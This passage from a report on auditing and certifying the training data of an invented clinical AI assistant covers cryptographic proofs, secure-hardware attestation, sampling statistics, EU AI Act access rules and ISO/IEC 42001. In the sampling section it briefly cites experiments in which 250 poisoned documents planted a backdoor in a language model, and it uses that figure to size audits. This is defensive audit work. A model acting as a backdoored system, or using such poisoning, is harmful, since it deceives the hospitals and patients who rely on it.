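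### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an examiner that a calculation is correct without revealing the data that went into it. For training, the company commits to a dataset, much as it would by publishing a hash, then proves that each update to the weights followed from that dataset. The examiner can check the proof without trusting the company or seeing any patient records.

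The obstacle to proving how a model was trained is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares systems for doing this and reports that one, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters. Proofs are more practical when fine-tuning trains only a small add-on to the model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of individual steps of this kind for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For one training example, the proof took between 122 and 249 seconds, the cryptographic commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the result took less than four seconds.

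At the slowest of those speeds, proving one pass through the invented company's 40,000 clinician-written examples would take one graphics chip about 8,900 hours, or roughly a year. The company could divide the work among many chips for perhaps $22,000, which is affordable for a medical product but thousands of times the cost of the training itself. The assistant would also have to use a model of about that size.

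Proofs that require less computation generally prove less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to authority-approved datasets without proving every training step. This greatly reduces computation, but the unproved steps seem to leave room for additional data. Liang and colleagues' own system needs only about 131 seconds for the operations it covers in a 13-billion-parameter model, because it proves a test score instead of the training. The company commits to a model before the examiner chooses the questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. This would be a good way to run a confidential test, but Liang and colleagues caution against treating the result as a guarantee of provenance. By contrast, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* goes beyond the published hashes described earlier and aims to prove that the declared data and training program produced the finished weights.

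### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware, such as the protected processor area that *Atlas* uses, requires much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the examiner has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key that leads back to the manufacturer. An examiner can then verify which program was running.

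*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers full training on a protected main processor often impractical for large models. It proposes sending the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics chip and rechecking a random sample of them. Newer graphics chips have their own protection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from this protection at under 7% when running a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

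Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used such chips for training in *PAL\*M*. Their software hashes each record and its position in the dataset as the training program reads it, so that nobody can swap or reorder records on the disk unnoticed. They trained a GPT-2 model and fine-tuned others with up to 8 billion parameters, and report an overhead below 11% for common operations. The overhead can be higher when the software reads a large dataset from disk; an analysis of one collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

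The hardware can also sign a record of each answer, which would let a hospital confirm that a reply came from the model in the training record. But Chantasantitam and colleagues do not cover physical attacks, such as tampering with the connections to memory. The company that trains the model often owns the machine, so an examiner may want to see where it is kept. The examiner must also read the training program, because if it downloads extra text, a valid signature would prove only that the program ran.

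| Method | Largest language model reported | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training computation, plus any re-runs |
| Liu and Sharma's recording software, described earlier | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time in the main tests |
| Liao and colleagues, fine-tuning only | 13 billion | Up to about 13 minutes for each one-example step |
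| Chantasantitam and colleagues | 124 million for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | Under 11% for common operations |

### What each method can show

An examiner may want to show that a company used a text, that it did not use the text, or that it used nothing beyond a declared list.

| Method | Access needed | This text was used | This text was not used | Nothing else was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
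| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and preferably a reference model | Weak for one text, better for a matched collection | No | No |
| Canaries and watermarks | Preparation before release, then probabilities or answers | Yes, with a known false-positive rate | No | No |
| Word-for-word extraction | Answers | Yes, though perhaps from a copy | No | No |
| Search of published training text | The full text | Yes, if the company published the real data | Only for exact wording, and only if the published data is complete | No |
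| Influence functions | Weights and training text | No, they estimate the effect of a text already known to be in the data | No | No |
| Choi and colleagues' protocol | Data, code and saved models | Yes, statistically | Partly | Partly, since it misses small additions |
| Proof of every training step | The proof and the committed dataset | Yes | Yes, after the starting model | Yes, after the starting model |
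| Secure hardware | Signed records, the training program and trust in the manufacturer | Yes | Yes, after the starting model | Yes, after the starting model |

For the last two methods, someone must also search the committed dataset to show that a particular text is missing. The examiner could do this, or the company could prove the result without revealing the other documents. The search would not rule out a paraphrase.

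If the foundation model's maker kept no suitable evidence during training, nobody can now prove that the 500 files were absent from the training data. The hospital could look for signs that they were present, but only if it has similar files that it never shared. To prepare better for the next batch, it can add a random nine-digit reference number to each file before sharing it and keep a dated record of the numbers.

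## Running an audit and deciding what can be certified

The auditor of the invented clinical assistant could be a notified body, a hospital group that wants to buy the product, or an independent firm that the developer hires. Each would do the work in much the same order.

### Agreeing the scope and getting access

The auditor and the developer first agree which claims to test. Each claim should be specific and dated, such as "On 1 March 2027, every guideline in the retrieval library was in force in the country listed beside it." "The assistant uses high-quality data" is too vague to check. The scope should identify each dataset by its Merkle root and the model by its hash, so that the developer cannot substitute a cleaned-up version later. It should also list what the audit leaves out, because a hospital might otherwise assume that the auditor had examined the pretraining text.

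Access largely determines what the auditor can find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on the companies that build the most advanced models, reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When assessors see confidential material, the companies can substantially influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can exert similar pressure. The contract should therefore let the auditor pick the samples and report any request the developer refused.

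### Reviewing documents, sampling and re-running steps

The auditor next checks the inclusion criteria, licences, datasheets and logs for contradictions. For example, a licence that starts in June does not cover articles the developer downloaded in March.

It helps to trace documents in both directions. The auditor traces backwards by picking documents from the dataset's list and looking for each one's download record and licence. The auditor traces forwards by picking entries from records the data team does not control, such as publishers' invoices and storage logs, and looking for them in the dataset's list. If an employee trained on 300 journal articles and left them off the list, the backward check would miss them, but the files might still appear in a storage log.

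An auditor can use computing bills as a rough check on whether a developer has declared all its training data. By the estimate used earlier, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 560 hours of Nvidia H100 time. If the bill shows 900 hours, the auditor should ask whether the extra time came from failed runs or undeclared data. This check would miss small additions, since 1% more text adds less than six hours.

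The auditor then draws a random sample of documents and examples for qualified people to read, and reruns selected steps from the saved inputs. Cleaning and deduplication should normally produce the same files each time, so the hashes should match. Training varies slightly from run to run, so the auditor compares test results instead. The auditor should pick the steps only after the developer has handed over its signed records. Some should be chosen at random and others because a mistake there could do the most harm, such as a filter that might delete short drug safety alerts.

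For a specialist assistant, the auditor can also supervise the final training run. The auditor checks the training program, loads the bought-in model and the declared data onto a machine that the developer cannot reach, runs the training and hashes the resulting model, which is the one the developer sells. For the invented assistant, the computing would cost about $1,450. Anyone who trusts the auditor then has good evidence, without a cryptographic proof, that the developer added nothing else. This does not check the model maker's earlier training.

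The findings should state whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. A model maker's letter saying that its sources are lawful does not settle the claim. Findings should also include numbers. "One example in 300 had the wrong dose" is more useful to a hospital than "labelling needs improvement", because the hospital can use it to estimate how many other examples are wrong.

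### How many documents to read

Suppose a share p of the documents is bad and the auditor reads n of them, chosen at random. Each choice misses the bad documents with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first four rows of the table apply this formula to 250 bad documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in the poisoning experiments described earlier, and to a single bad document. In the last row, the auditor reads 57,000 of the library's 60,000 documents without repeats, so the chance of finding the one bad document equals the share read, 95%.

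| Collection | Bad documents | Documents read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million documents | 250 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 million documents | 250 | 1.2 million | 95% |
| The invented library of 60,000 | 250 | 720 | 95% |
| The invented library of 60,000 | 1 | 720 | 1.2% |
| The invented library of 60,000 | 1 | 57,000 | 95% |

Reading 720 documents at ten minutes each takes 120 hours. Reading 1.2 million takes 200,000 hours, more than a century for one full-time reader. Sampling is therefore practical for the library but not for finding a few hundred bad documents in pretraining text. Even in the library, sampling is a poor way to find one retracted trial. Software should check every document against the retraction lists, so that readers can look for faults the lists don't cover.

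The calculation assumes that readers recognise every bad document they see. If they recognise only half, a sample of 720 gives a 78% chance of catching one instead of 95%, and the auditor needs about 1,440 documents to get back to 95%. No sample is large enough to catch a false guideline that fools every reader. The auditor can measure the readers' skill by slipping known bad documents into their pile. If they catch 16 out of 20, the sample should grow from 720 to about 900.

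Auditors can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of label errors. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This follows from the formula above, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 examples therefore puts the limit at about 1%, which still allows up to about 400 wrong examples among the invented developer's 40,000. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

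An audit can support a low limit on the overall error rate but only a much higher one for an important subject. Suppose 5% of the examples concern high-risk drugs. A sample of 300 would include about 15 of them, and even if all 15 were correct, the auditor could conclude only that the error rate for those drugs is below about 18%. The auditor should draw a separate sample of 300 from that group.

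### What a notified body may see

Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets, where relevant and limited to what the body needs for its task. The body may inspect the data remotely and demand further evidence or tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed, and subject to trade secret law.

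If the training data does not meet the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. The hypothetical developer could easily do this to correct a fault in its fine-tuning examples, but only the model maker could retrain to correct a fault in the pretraining text. The Act leaves unclear whether Article 10 covers pretraining text. If it does, a developer whose application fails because of that text might be unable to fix the problem itself.

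These powers apply to medical devices under the amended Article 43, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment also added checks on the developer's quality management, including periodic audits. This largely addresses the criticism in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written before the change, that several assessment procedures in product law lacked such audits.

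A right to full access is of little use if the developer does not have the data. Annex VII does not specify who must grant access when a model maker holds the data. The written agreement the Act requires between the developer and the model maker is the obvious place to settle this, but a small developer may be unable to get the model maker to agree.

Developers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance instead of using a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues explain that this applies to systems for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include helping judges research the law and protecting a water supply. These developers must meet Article 10, but the Act does not require an outside body to check their data before sale.

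### How many notified bodies are ready

The EU had 53 notified bodies for medical devices in February 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Probably few, if any, have been designated under the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, expected that the designation procedure might not begin until early 2027, because it depends on further EU and national rules. The EU acknowledges in the Omnibus that countries were late in setting up their assessment frameworks.

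The Omnibus lets existing device bodies assess the AI requirements in the meantime if their earlier approval covered certain points, including independence and expertise, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This should prevent a complete standstill, but it does not increase the number of people who can judge training data. Team-NB expects bottlenecks as the August 2028 deadline approaches.

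Device certification is already slow. Among the bodies that had issued a new certificate covering both the quality system and the product, 51% said it usually took 13 to 18 months from the signed contract, and 31% said 19 to 24 months. A developer that needs 18 months would have to sign by early February 2027 to finish before the AI duties begin on 2 August 2028. Good records may help, since 38 of the 52 bodies that handle ordinary devices said that half or fewer of their submissions were complete.

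### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without waiting for a notified body. This international standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the standard includes data governance controls, so an auditor may well ask how the developer approves new data sources.

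An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, not a dataset or model. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the AI Act's focus on individual systems. BSI, which sells certification, acknowledges that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". A company could hold a valid certificate and still have a retracted trial in its library, if it had a reasonable procedure for finding and removing such documents.

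The rules for certifying bodies reflect the same division. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer to judge Annex VII assessors by a standard for certifying products, because the assessors examine the technical documentation as well as the quality system. The rules for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 build on a standard for certifying management systems, to which ISO/IEC 42006 added AI requirements in July 2025. India's accreditation board, NABCB, quotes one of these AI requirements in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), which says a certifying body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, data protection, information security or risk.

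An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful for data that changes often. An audit of the retrieval library covers its contents on one date, and the developer may replace documents that night. For the certificate, auditors examine the management system and can check whether the update procedure works from month to month. A hospital should ask for both the certificate and the library audit, and should not accept the certificate as evidence about the documents.

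### What can be certified for the invented assistant

The table classifies each of the five claims for each data layer, assuming that the developer kept the hashes, licences and logs described earlier. "Certifiable now" means that an independent body could gather enough evidence today for a formal finding against written criteria, even if nobody yet offers such a certificate. "Attestable only" means that someone can sign a statement but outsiders cannot adequately check it. "Not provable at present" means that nobody could produce convincing evidence. The classifications are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

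| Data layer | Origin | Rights | Integrity | Fitness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Attestable only: just the model maker can see the sources | Attestable only: the model maker holds the licences and crawling records | Attestable only: outsiders have no files to hash | Not provable at present: no accepted test shows whether general web text suits medical use | Not provable at present: the run is over, and nobody can add the missing records |
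| Continued pretraining | Certifiable now: the auditor can compare a sample with publishers' copies | Certifiable now, if the licences expressly cover training | Certifiable now: hashes reveal changes | Certifiable now: experts can apply the inclusion criteria to a sample | Certifiable now, if the auditor supervises the run |
| Instruction and preference examples | Certifiable now: named clinicians signed their work | Certifiable now: contracts and hospital permissions cover them | Certifiable now: hashes reveal changes | Certifiable now: other experts can relabel a sample | Certifiable now, if the auditor supervises the run |
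| Synthetic data | Certifiable now: logs identify the prompt, source and generator | Attestable only: nobody can rule out that the generator copied protected text | Certifiable now: hashes reveal changes | Certifiable now: clinicians can compare a sample with its sources | Certifiable now, if the auditor supervises the run |
| Retrieval library | Certifiable now: the auditor can match documents to the issuers' copies | Certifiable now: licences cover search and display | Certifiable now: hashes reveal changes | Certifiable now, for one date: the auditor can check that guidelines are in force | Certifiable now: the index lists every document |
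| Test set | Certifiable now: the hospitals can confirm their cases | Certifiable now: agreements with hospitals cover the use | Certifiable now: hashes reveal changes | Certifiable now, if the cases are newer than the foundation model | Certifiable now: the auditor can rerun every case |

Of the 30 entries, 24 are certifiable now, but they contain only about 0.015% as much text as the foundation model's pretraining data. A vendor could truthfully advertise "independently certified data" based on those 24, so customers should ask which layers the certificate covers.

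A certificate of fitness depends heavily on the criteria used. If the hypothetical developer sets lenient criteria, an honest auditor will confirm that the data meets them. European dataset standards could eventually provide a common measure, but they are unfinished. Until they are ready, certificates should list the criteria beside the finding, so that a hospital can see whether the data was judged suitable for its own patients.

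### Where the demands and the evidence differ

The largest gap is the origin of pretraining text, which the FDA requests in its draft guidance and Article 10 may require. The developer can offer only the model maker's statement. The FDA's request is not binding, but a European developer has less flexibility if the wider reading of Article 10 prevails, because a notified body cannot examine text that no one will provide.

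A second gap is that the developer cannot show that the pretraining text suits the intended patients, although it can show this for its own examples and test cases. For the pretraining text, it has to rely on Article 10, which allows datasets to meet the article's requirements in combination, and on tests of the finished assistant.

An auditor could certify all five claims for the retrieval library, but Article 10 mostly doesn't cover the library. A hospital can fill this gap by asking in its purchasing contract for the list of documents, their dates and the result of the latest retraction check.

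Neither regulator asks for much evidence on rights or completeness. Copyright law deals with unlicensed copying after it happens. Asking for so little evidence on completeness is harder to excuse, because a developer of this size needs few resources to supervise the final training run. Requiring that supervision would be a sensible addition to the European dataset standards.

### A minimum standard for three levels of use

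A proportionate standard would require more evidence when a mistake could do more harm and when the user is less likely to notice it. No regulator has adopted the standard proposed below. It is inferred from the evidence above, and its thresholds are judgements.

| Requirement | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Finding a clause that the user then reads | Suggesting a treatment or drafting a brief that a professional checks | Giving advice that people must act on with little chance to check it |
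| Developer's records | Source, date and licence of every library document | The same for all training data, with signed hashes | As for medium |
| Random sample | 60 library documents | 300 library documents and 300 training examples | 3,000 of each |
| Serious-error rate ruled out if the sample has none | Above 5% | Above 1% | Above 0.1% |
| Foundation model | Name, version and public summary | Written answers from the model maker, or its refusal | Training text that an auditor can search |
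| Training run | Developer's signed description | Log linking the data to the model | Auditor supervises the final run |
| Testing | Developer's own tests | New, private cases | New, private cases run by the auditor, then monitoring in use |
| Who checks | Someone outside the data team | Independent auditor, at launch and after major changes | As for medium, and every year |
| Reading time | 10 hours | 75 hours | 750 hours |

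At every level, software should also check the whole library for retracted, overruled or superseded documents. Reading times assume ten minutes per document and five per example. Only errors that could cause real harm should count as serious, because a single serious error fails the audit. A developer with a true serious-error rate of 0.05% would be within the 0.1% limit but would pass a check of 3,000 examples only about 22% of the time. An auditor could instead agree in advance to allow one serious error in a larger sample of about 4,750.

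The invented assistant belongs in the middle column as long as doctors have time to read the guideline behind each suggestion. If the developer sold it for emergencies, it would belong in the right column.

The most debatable requirement is that models for high-consequence uses have searchable training text. It would exclude most of the best commercial models, and no study has shown that assistants built on searchable text are safer. The argument for it is that nobody reliably catches mistakes in these uses, so an auditor needs every available way to look for contamination and known bad sources. If a closed model is much more accurate, it is probably better to redesign the product so that a professional can check each answer, which would lower it to the medium level.

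Few cost estimates have been published. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At an assumed rate of €150 an hour for expert readers, the reading alone would cost €1,500 at the low level, €11,250 at the medium level and €112,500 at the high level. The medium level would cost about a quarter to a half of the Commission's estimate, and the high level roughly three to five times that estimate.

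### Cost, trade secrets and patient privacy

Small developers can reasonably object that €112,500 of reading would keep them out of the market, while large companies could easily afford it. The benefit is also unmeasured. The objection is convincing for low-consequence uses, where the proposal requires little more than a company needs to run its library properly. It is weaker for an assistant whose mistakes nobody would catch. Several buyers can also share one audit, and a repeat audit need only cover the data that has changed and include a new test of the finished model.

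Developers have trade secrets too. A company that buys its foundation model has little to protect except its curated data and examples, and its auditor may later work for a competitor. The auditor can read the sample on the developer's own computers and take away only hashes, counts and findings. Secrecy is a good reason for model makers to set similar limits on searches of their pretraining text, but a poor reason to refuse every search. How much to publish is a separate question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from October 2026 on a dispute over which parts of independent AI reviews become public. For a specialist assistant, publishing the scope, criteria, sample sizes and unresolved claims would give customers most of what they need without exposing the data.

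Patients may object that an audit shows their records to another stranger. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) accepts that notified bodies' access must comply with EU data protection law. Sampling limits the exposure, since an auditor who checks 300 files need not see the rest. Hospitals can reduce it further by doing part of the check themselves. The auditor picks 300 entries from the developer's log, and each hospital compares the entries that came from it with its original records and reports only whether they match.

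This does not work as well for the sensitive data that developers may use to check for bias. Article 4a forbids other parties from accessing that data, while Annex VII gives notified bodies full access to training and test data, and neither provision mentions the other. The developer must delete the data afterwards, so before the bias check begins it should ask its notified body whether an assessor can approve the method in advance and watch the developer's staff run it without seeing any individual's record.
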